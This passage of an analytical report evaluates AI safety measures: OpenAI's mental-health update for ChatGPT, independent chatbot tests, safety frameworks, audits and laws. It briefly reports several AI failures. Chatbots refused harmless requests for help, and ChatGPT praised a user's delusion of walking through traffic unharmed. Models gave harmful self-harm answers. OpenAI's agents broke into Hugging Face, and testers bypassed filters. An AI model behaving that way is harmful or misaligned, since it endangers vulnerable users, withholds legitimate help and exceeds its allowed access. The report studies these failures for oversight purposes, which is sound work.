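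The baselines differ too, but that can't explain the whole gap. If the clinicians' figure and the automated one held for the same cases, the October model would have failed 61% as often as GPT-4o and 11% as often as the August GPT-5. The August model would then have failed about five and a half times as often as GPT-4o (0.61 / 0.11), which is hard to believe. For suicide and self-harm, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.2, so the different baselines might explain most of the gap there.

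The remaining difference is between human and automated judges. Clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. Such disagreement can make a real improvement look smaller. If each clinician mislabeled 15% of responses at random, they would agree about 75% of the time, and a true fall in bad responses from 30% to 10% would look like a fall from 36% to 22%, a reduction of 39% instead of two thirds. So the clinicians' result may be compatible with the 65% reduction from production traffic. But clinicians may also disagree because their views of good care differ, in which case there is no single true rate to recover.

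OpenAI doesn't report how often its judge models agreed with the clinicians. That rate would help a reader choose between the figures. Other researchers have published this kind of check. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that VERA-MH, a test of chatbots' responses to people at risk, had a reliability of 0.77 among clinicians and an alignment of 0.81 between its judge model and the clinicians' consensus.

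The clinicians' sample sizes also look larger than they are. The three add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so each *n* probably includes responses from both the old and the new model. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate, which affects whether a reduction of about 39% could be due to chance. With about 338 mental health responses per model, a fall from 40% to 24% would clearly exceed chance, but a fall from 10% to 6% might not.

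### How far to trust the production figure

The estimate from real traffic is closest to what a reader wants to know, but OpenAI doesn't give its starting rate, number of conversations or margin of error. It is also a before-and-after comparison, and for suicide and self-harm it doesn't separate the new model from the other safeguards.

The main difficulty, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that these conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At these rates, small differences in method can change the results a lot. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

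False alarms distort the comparison unless their share of flagged conversations stays constant. Suppose the model fails in 20% of real crises and never in false alarms. If half of the flagged conversations are real crises in August and a quarter are in October, the failure rate among flagged conversations falls from 10% to 5%, even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI expects to keep refining its taxonomies and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It doesn't say whether the definitions and the detector stayed the same between August and October.

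The addendum allows a rough check on whether the work with clinicians caused the improvement. OpenAI also tested nine kinds of forbidden content unrelated to users in distress, such as hate, extremism and personal data. Failures fell in eight of them, with a median reduction of about 26%, and failures on sexually exploitative content fell by 58%. Failures on the addendum's two self-harm tests fell by 47% and 44%, so some of that gain may come from a general improvement in the model rather than from the work with clinicians. Failures on mental health and emotional reliance fell so much further that a general improvement is unlikely to explain the change, even allowing for the choice of cases.

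There is less information on side effects. On a test of 4,000 short factual questions, the share of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI gives no figure for crisis messages sent to people who weren't in crisis. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that month that the company's restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He was writing about ChatGPT's restrictions in general, so his remark doesn't show how much the October update contributed.

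### Was the August model a fair baseline?

Shortly before OpenAI's report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, a test of the August version of GPT-5. The center sent 120 prompts on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs to both GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%). If the August version really was worse than GPT-4o, part of the improvement OpenAI reported only made up for that decline.

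Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.525 × 0.475 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) = 0.064

The difference is therefore 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +22, so GPT-5 might have been much worse than GPT-4o or slightly better.

The samples weren't independent, however, because both models got the same prompts. In a paired comparison, only the prompts on which the models differed carry information. If GPT-5 alone gave a harmful answer to *b* prompts and GPT-4o alone to *c*, the standard error is

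√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / 120] / 120

CCDH's totals show that *b* − *c* is 11, but not what *b* and *c* are. If GPT-5 failed on every prompt that GPT-4o failed on and on 11 others (*b* = 11, *c* = 0), the interval runs from 4 to 14 points and GPT-5 was clearly worse on this test. If *b* was 30 and *c* was 19, the interval runs from −2 to 20 points, which includes zero.

The prompts also seem to repeat. Stamatis and colleagues, who reran the test as part of their study of Ash, describe a set of 30 prompts, ten on each of three topics, with an added line claiming that the answer is for a presentation. So CCDH's 120 answers may come from 30 questions asked about four times each. Someone with the full data should then calculate the difference between the models on each question and how much those 30 differences vary. The interval is about 0 to 18 if their standard deviation is 25 points, and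 −6 to 24 if it is 40 points. We can't tell which is right from the totals alone, so the test is suggestive evidence that the August model was worse.

In CCDH's other main result, GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That difference is too large to be chance, but it's less obvious that the change is bad. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a study in which four licensed mental health professionals included keeping the conversation open in their definition of safe behaviour in a crisis, and found that few models did so consistently. We can't tell from CCDH's count whether GPT-5 got better or worse, because it mixes dangerous offers, such as extending a starvation diet, with invitations to keep talking, which may be what a desperate person needs.

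Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports two objections from OpenAI. The test predated the October update, and CCDH had used the API, the interface for software developers, which lacks some of the app's protections. The test did predate the update, so it can't refute OpenAI's claims about the October model. A deliberate change may also explain the result. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it safely could, whereas earlier models either complied or refused. GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o had refused to write, and people can reasonably disagree about how harmful that is.

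Even if CCDH's difference is real and the August model failed 1.2 times as often as GPT-4o, OpenAI's 65% fall from the August rate would still be a 58% fall from GPT-4o's rate.

Other evidence, however, suggests that using the August GPT-5 as the baseline makes OpenAI's progress look smaller. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's figures and some simplifying assumptions that, up to July 2025, ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses about 60% of the time in hard conversations about suicide. It puts the rate at 20% for the August model, a large improvement, and 8% for the October version. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by showing the clinicians responses from all three models.

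### Independent tests of later models

Results from outside OpenAI after October are mixed. Stamatis and colleagues ran the CCDH prompts on three generations of the model through the API. The table gives the share of harmful answers to the original prompts, without the line about a presentation:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 54% |
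| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 45% |

Both newer models did worse than GPT-5. On two other safety tests, all three scored close to 100%, so a developer could support almost any claim about their safety by choosing the test. GPT-5 averaged about 20% on the first test, far below CCDH's 53% for nominally the same model and similar prompts. The scoring or the exact version must have differed. Most of the researchers work for the company behind Ash, which competes with ChatGPT for these users. They tested the models without the ChatGPT app's safeguards.

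A more recent study, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), put 30 questions about suicide to GPT-5.3 in March 2026, 100 times each through the app and 100 times each through the API. Clinicians had previously rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. On the five high-risk questions, ChatGPT answered directly 41% of the time in the app and 61% of the time through the API, which supports OpenAI's objection to CCDH's method. On the six very-high-risk questions, it answered directly more often in the app, 35 times out of 600 compared with once out of 600 through the API.

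Of those 35 answers, 25 were to a single question. The app's rate of direct answers to the high-risk questions ranged from 18% to 97%, and without the question with the highest rate, the average would fall from 41% to about 27%. Cantor and colleagues account for such differences with a statistical model in which each question has its own underlying rate. The same kind of model would also suit CCDH's data.

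An earlier study, which seems to have used the same questions, found that ChatGPT answered high-risk ones directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The study also found ChatGPT reluctant to answer harmless requests, such as one for online resources for people with suicidal thoughts. By March 2026, ChatGPT answered that request every time. It had apparently become more careful with dangerous questions and more willing to help people who wanted help. The October update may have contributed, but OpenAI released several models between the two studies, and the studies may have coded the answers differently.

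ChatGPT's answers seem to be worse in longer conversations about delusions. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) describes how a psychiatrist and a psychologist played patients with various conditions in chats with the free version of ChatGPT. When one character claimed he could walk through traffic unharmed, the chatbot praised his "god-mode energy". The article came out two months after the update but doesn't date the chats. If the chat about traffic took place after 3 October, the update didn't eliminate such answers.

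The common weakness may be handling subtle signs of crisis. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a test with 2,160 simulated crises, GPT-5's responses improved the situation in 76.4% of cases at the earliest crisis stage and in 93.0% at the fourth. Better detection doesn't guarantee safer advice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-5-mini on mental health scenarios. Crisis detection rose from 8.03 to 8.95 out of 10, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28, with the sharpest drop in a scenario about panic attacks. GPT-5-mini wasn't ChatGPT's default model, but OpenAI should check the default model for the same trade-off.

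### What happened to users

All of these studies examine text that a model wrote, and there is little evidence on the people who read it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis" (psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use). Six were conceptual and the seventh used simulated users.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at one American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. ChatGPT appears by name in the records of 15 of them. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

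Twenty-four of the 28 cases were recorded after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that GPT-4o was known for flattering its users, but stress that their design can't establish a cause. The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o was the cause, since ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and doctors became more likely to ask about chatbots. Fifteen cases over more than three years are far too few to show whether anything changed in October 2025.

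Bergson and colleagues say their prevalence of 0.013% is close to OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. This is probably a coincidence, because they counted, over several years, psychiatric patients whose chatbot use made them worse, while OpenAI counted users or messages with possible symptoms, whatever the cause.

### A verdict for each link

| Link in the chain | Best evidence | Verdict |
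|---|---|---|
| Activity | OpenAI's account of the clinicians' work, the taxonomies and the retraining | Well documented |
| Output | New default model on 3 October, rerouting, hotlines, break reminders | The model was in use; the coverage of the other measures is unknown |
| Responses in tests | 61–94% fewer failures in automated tests, 39–52% fewer undesired responses according to clinicians | Improved, by an amount that depends on the cases, the baseline and the judge |
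| Responses in real use | OpenAI's estimate of 65–80% fewer failures | Probably improved; nobody outside OpenAI can check the size |
| Responses of later models | Independent tests of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 | Mixed; nobody has shown that the gain lasted |
| Users' behaviour, such as seeking help | None | Unknown |
| Harm to users | Case records that can't separate before from after | Unknown |

### A study of users

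The largest gap in the evidence is whether better responses leave users better off. OpenAI could not fairly test this by giving some users the August model again, because its own clinicians consider the October model safer. It could instead give everyone the current safeguards and test an addition whose value is uncertain, such as offering to help the user write to a friend.

OpenAI would invite adults to join the trial well before any crisis, and an outside university would run it. Half of the accounts, chosen at random, would get the addition. Seven days after a conversation with signs of suicidal intent, the researchers would ask participants how they felt and whether they had contacted a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust. They would register the plan in advance, including the condition that OpenAI withdraws the addition if it doesn't increase such contacts or if distress rises.

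Suppose 20% of people in crisis would seek help anyway and the addition raises this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs answers from about 1,100 people in each of its two groups. If 1% of participants have a conversation with ChatGPT while in crisis within six months, and half of those answer the questions, the trial needs about 440,000 participants. That is roughly one in 1,800 of the 800 million weekly users that eWeek mentions, so OpenAI is almost the only organization that could run it.

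Even this trial would be too small to show whether the measure reduces suicide attempts or deaths, the outcomes that matter most. If 2% of the people in crisis attempted suicide within six months, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 10,800 people per group, and detecting a fall in deaths would take far more. Researchers could link consenting participants' data to hospital records and follow them for longer. In the meantime, they should describe help-seeking as a proxy.

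An ethics board would have to approve the trial, and an independent committee should watch the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group does worse. Participants need to know beforehand what happens if their messages suggest immediate danger, because a researcher who reads such a message has to act on it. The conversations should stay on OpenAI's systems, where the university team can check a sample with names removed, and participants should be able to withdraw and have their data deleted. The team should publish only totals large enough that nobody can recognise a person in them.

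These protections would keep some vulnerable people out of the trial. People who agree to let researchers follow them may be less isolated or less suspicious than those who refuse, and someone with paranoid delusions is especially unlikely to sign up. The trial would also leave out teenagers. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, was 16. Researchers would need a separate study for teenagers, with parental consent, which some of those most at risk would not want to ask for.

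## Judging commitments, safety frameworks and laws

A promise, a safety framework or a law reduces harm only if it changes somebody's decisions, for example by leading a company to delay a launch or pay for better security. A phishing filter, by contrast, acts on each request directly. To judge a promise, framework or law, an evaluator has to compare what a company did with what it would have done otherwise.

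### The changed-decision test

Suppose a developer's framework forbids launching a model if outside testers can bypass its filter within a day. The testers find a bypass in two hours, and the company launches three weeks late. If the marketing team had already postponed the launch, the rule changed nothing. If meeting minutes show that managers wanted to launch on schedule and safety staff stopped them by citing the rule, the rule probably caused the delay. The evaluator can then check whether the repaired filter was harder to bypass.

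Plans that a company wrote before a decision are the best evidence of what it would have done without the rule. The behaviour of rivals that have no such rule also helps. Decisions that cost the company money are the most informative, because a rule that requires what a company already wants to do will always look successful.

Looking only for blocked launches can miss rules that work. If a developer knows that its next model will need expensive security, it may build that security a year early, and the rule will never have to block a launch. Evaluators should therefore also look for changes in budgets and preparations.

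### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So the old and new policies differ mainly when safeguards are inadequate and a competitor is close.

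Showing that the removal changed a decision would require finding a model that Anthropic continued to develop in that situation. Outsiders can't easily do this, because Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate. The removal does show that the pledge was weak protection, since the company could withdraw it without anyone's permission. It is also slight evidence that Anthropic thought the pledge might one day force it to stop, because dropping a promise that would never matter brings criticism for no benefit.

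The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. But a company can slow down without a pledge. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of the company's latest model to strengthen its safety. If companies sometimes pause without being required to, an evaluator can't assume that a rule caused every pause that happens under it.

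OpenAI's decision in August is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because it stopped work already in progress. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "critical" hacking capability, the highest level in its framework. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls.

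The cause is less clear. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a model at that level is being developed, not just when it is released, so the rule may have worked as intended. But OpenAI had learned 18 days earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That embarrassment led to other pauses and might have led to this one without any framework. One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether OpenAI tightened its controls equally on less capable models, since the break-in was a reason to do that and the framework's rules for critical models were not.

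The pause can't have delayed Astra's release by more than 27 days, since AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the start of the release to 3 September. To estimate the delay more closely, an evaluator would need to know how much of the work stopped and when each part resumed. The pause made people safer only if the new controls work, which OpenAI could test with the kind of simulated escapes described earlier.

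Two cases aren't enough to tell how often companies change course. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is closer to a systematic test, though it concerns warnings from outside evaluators rather than rules. It collected 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023 and identified 211 findings of a possible safety hazard in a particular developer's models. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response and linked it to the finding. The study found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

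The share of warnings that companies ignored could be well below 86%, because a company that fixes a fault without announcing it looks the same in this study as one that does nothing. The other 14% of findings may not all be successes for the evaluators either, since a company might credit an outside report for a change it was about to make, and the study doesn't establish that the changes worked.

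### What three scorings measure

Researchers have also scored companies' promises and policies, which is easier than investigating their decisions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, using only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

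*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company on six subjects, choosing for themselves how to weight the indicators.

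| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 16 companies' White House commitments | 12 companies' safety frameworks | 9 companies' safety practices |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Mean 53% | Median 18% | Median D− |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |
| A weak area | Security of model weights, 17% on average | Defining risk tolerance, all below 25% | Planning for existential risk, best grade D+ |

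Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could be at most 20.8%.

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public description of the company's security, not that thieves can easily copy its model. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say how gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

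High scores can be misleading too. Eight companies received all four points for labelling AI-generated images and sound, although they make no models that produce either. Those four points are worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to reward any constructive step, even if the company also did something that contradicted it.

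The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that followed two months later scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies disclose what they did differently because of a commitment, which is the information needed to apply the changed-decision test.

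Some of the numbers also depend on who did the scoring. Before discussing their disagreements, the two researchers gave the same answer for 75.6% of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, and 75.6% is roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. For example, it's hard to decide whether a company has done enough to count as "advancing privacy".

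Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, and they caution that this may not reflect what the companies do. They found that most frameworks don't state a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, given as a probability and a severity (for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills more than 100 people). These frameworks instead use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, so no one can show that a company has exceeded its limit.

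The Future of Life Institute's index covers the results of outside safety benchmarks as well as companies' documents, and this edition added indicators on companies' responses to major incidents and the military use of their models. But ten of the 37 indicators concern the sharing of information, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute itself calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Changes to the indicators also make grades harder to compare over time. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in this edition, which may not mean that its practices got worse.

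### The case for scoring documents

A high score in the first two studies is therefore mainly evidence of disclosure, and a high score in the index is partly evidence of it. Disclosure is still worth measuring. Anthropic had published its pledge, so people could object to its removal. Scoring public documents also lets each company control its result and lets anyone check the scorers' work, which isn't possible with a ranking based on confidential interviews.

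Companies can also use detailed scores to see what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The gap was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have used for decades.

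Mistral, the French developer ranked last in the index, didn't return the survey. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced models. A company with that view could object that it has no plan for existential risk because it doesn't believe in the danger, and that its F on that subject only shows that it disagrees with the graders. The objection has some force, because experts also disagree about existential risk. But it explains much less of Mistral's F on current harms, where the evidence includes weak results on safety benchmarks.

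### Independent verification

Somebody outside the company has to check what it publishes. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law, SB 315, provides for audits.

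The auditor's access limits what an audit can establish. To check a claim that a filter stops 95% of attempts at biological misuse, an auditor needs the version of the system that customers use, a copy without the filter, the scoring rules and a sample of real traffic. The auditor should draw that sample, since a company could pick an easy one. To find out whether a rule changed a decision, the auditor also needs launch plans, meeting minutes and private interviews with staff. The auditor must be able to set the scope as well. OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in to examine a single week, which left out the earlier warnings.

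The UK's AISI has tested many leading models, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that developers cooperate voluntarily. Developers don't have to provide a model before release or act when AISI's assessment differs from their own. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's protection, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, verify safety claims and halt deployment.

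According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access, and a major change to a system or its safeguards would trigger a new assessment. Reassessment would help with the problem that models change faster than anyone can study them. The committee heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but also heard that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee argues convincingly that nobody can currently enforce those promises, but it can't show that a regulator would reduce harm, because the UK has not yet had one to evaluate.

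Payment creates a different problem, because an evaluator who relies on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, since AISI is a government body and METR takes no payment from developers for its reviews. The paper proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

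*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The trial is a model for evaluating an audit law because it measured pollution as well as the quality of the audits. However, pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so rechecking would be harder in AI.

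Evaluators who take no fee can still have conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He argues that the rules overlook recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, allow donors to keep undisclosed stakes in the companies, and can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models. An unpaid reviewer could have that fear too. His post is polemical and its main example is invented, so it identifies ways an evaluation could be biased but doesn't show that any was. People in this small field do change jobs, though. Carnegie's report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

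The public also needs to see the details of an audit, not only a statement that it took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might use a favourable report on a narrow question to defend itself in court over a different harm. An auditor should publish the scope, the access received, the findings and any disagreement with the company, and say whether the company could remove or block anything. The Belfer Center found few public responses, so the company should also have to reply to each serious finding by a fixed date, and the auditor should test the fix.

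Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see decisions as managers make them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Amodei's sequel in November included independent evaluators among his principles for legislation.

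The promise is an activity, and the presence of evaluators in the building would be an output. The intermediate outcome would be a decision that changed after an evaluator objected. Each company could publish how many launches and large training runs its evaluators reviewed beforehand, how often they objected, and what happened next. A year without objections would be hard to interpret, because the company might have been careful, or the evaluators might have been too friendly or too badly informed to object. Embedded evaluators are particularly exposed to the pressures that Bak-Coleman describes, since they work beside the people they assess. Fixed terms and a ban on taking a job at the company for some years afterwards would reduce those pressures.

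### Complying with a law and reducing risk

A company can comply fully with a law that has no effect on risk. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. A developer that takes seven months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with one of its break-ins, can still report it on time.

Laws that punish companies for breaking their own promises also give them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to stop training if a model passes a stated test, and another commits to "consider appropriate measures". Only the first developer can clearly violate its commitment. If its lawyers replace that commitment with the second developer's wording, compliance rises to 100%, but the developer no longer has to stop training. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most frameworks, attached to decisions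 as important as pausing development. They also note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. Anyone evaluating the law should therefore track the wording of the frameworks as well as the number of violations.

The table proposes an indicator of effect for each of five common duties:

| Legal duty | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of an effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
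| Publish and follow a safety framework | The framework is public, and auditors find no violations | Launches or training runs that the company changed because of the framework, and the security it added |
| Report serious incidents | Share of known incidents reported on time | Days from event to discovery; repeats of the same failure at any developer |
| Undergo an audit | The auditor delivered a report | Share of serious faults repaired and confirmed by a new test |
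| Test models before release | Test results filed | Time that experts need to bypass safeguards, and what novices can do with the released model |
| Protect whistleblowers | A reporting channel exists | Share of serious problems that staff raised before any harm, and how often the company acted |

These indicators still need a comparison. Developers usually release the same model everywhere, so people in Texas can't serve as a control group for a law in California. It might be better to compare companies. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so evaluators could compare developers just above that threshold with those just below it. But very few companies develop the most advanced models, and even fewer are close to the threshold. Evaluators could also compare practices within a company. If a developer starts to find incidents faster in the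 areas that a law covers but not in others, the law is a plausible cause. If it speeds up equally in all areas, the cause may be something else, such as better monitoring software.

Judging SB 53 only by the harm it prevents would be unfair, because Singer and colleagues describe its purpose as easing governments' evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn something from the frameworks and incident reports that they wouldn't otherwise have known, and use it. California could publish a yearly list of such cases. The law will have failed at this aim if officials never cite the reports in a decision, however many they receive.

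### Programmes that train researchers

Programmes that fund or train safety researchers are the measures furthest removed from the harms they aim to prevent, so their organisers usually count alumni and papers. MATS, one of the best known, pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports a survey of alumni from its first four rounds, of whom 72 (46%) responded. Of those respondents, 78% were working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) or control (containing systems that don't), and 68% had published alignment research.

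The first figure, 78%, could be far off because it leaves out the alumni who didn't answer the survey. About 56 of roughly 157 alumni said they worked in the field. The share of all alumni would be 36% if none of the non-respondents did, and 90% if all of them did. People who have left the field are probably less inclined to fill in a survey about it, so the true share may well be below 78%. Organisers can narrow the range without much effort by looking up the missing alumni's current jobs.

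It is harder to tell what these people would have done without the programme. They had applied because they already wanted to work on AI safety, and MATS picked those it thought most promising. Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 78 of them later work in the field, but so do 60 of 100 equally good applicants it turned away. The programme then added 18 researchers. If it cost $5 million, that is about $278,000 for each additional researcher, compared with $64,000 for each of the 78. That may still be good value, but a donor comparing it with other uses of the money needs the higher figure.

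A lottery would show a programme's effect better than asking alumni what they would have done without it, because people are poor judges of this and grateful alumni may give the programme too much credit. Popular programmes turn away many good applicants, and selectors often can't say whether the person in 95th place is better than the one in 105th. Organisers could admit the clearest cases as usual, draw lots among the next 40 applicants for the last 20 places, and follow the lottery's winners and losers for three years. One round would not settle much with only 20 people in each group, so organisers would have to pool results from several rounds or programmes.

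Even the lottery would measure only the programme's effect on careers. If a laboratory has one vacancy and an alumnus gets it, the programme has changed who does the work and perhaps how well, but the number of researchers stays the same. Counting papers has a similar problem, because another team may have been about to publish the same result. An evaluator could take a random sample of alumni's papers from three years ago and ask developers whether they changed a safeguard because of any of them. For each paper that led to a change, specialists who don't know which programme funded it could estimate how much later somebody else would have found the same result. Bringing a useful safeguard forward by a year is valuable, and the safeguard's effect can be measured like that of any other.
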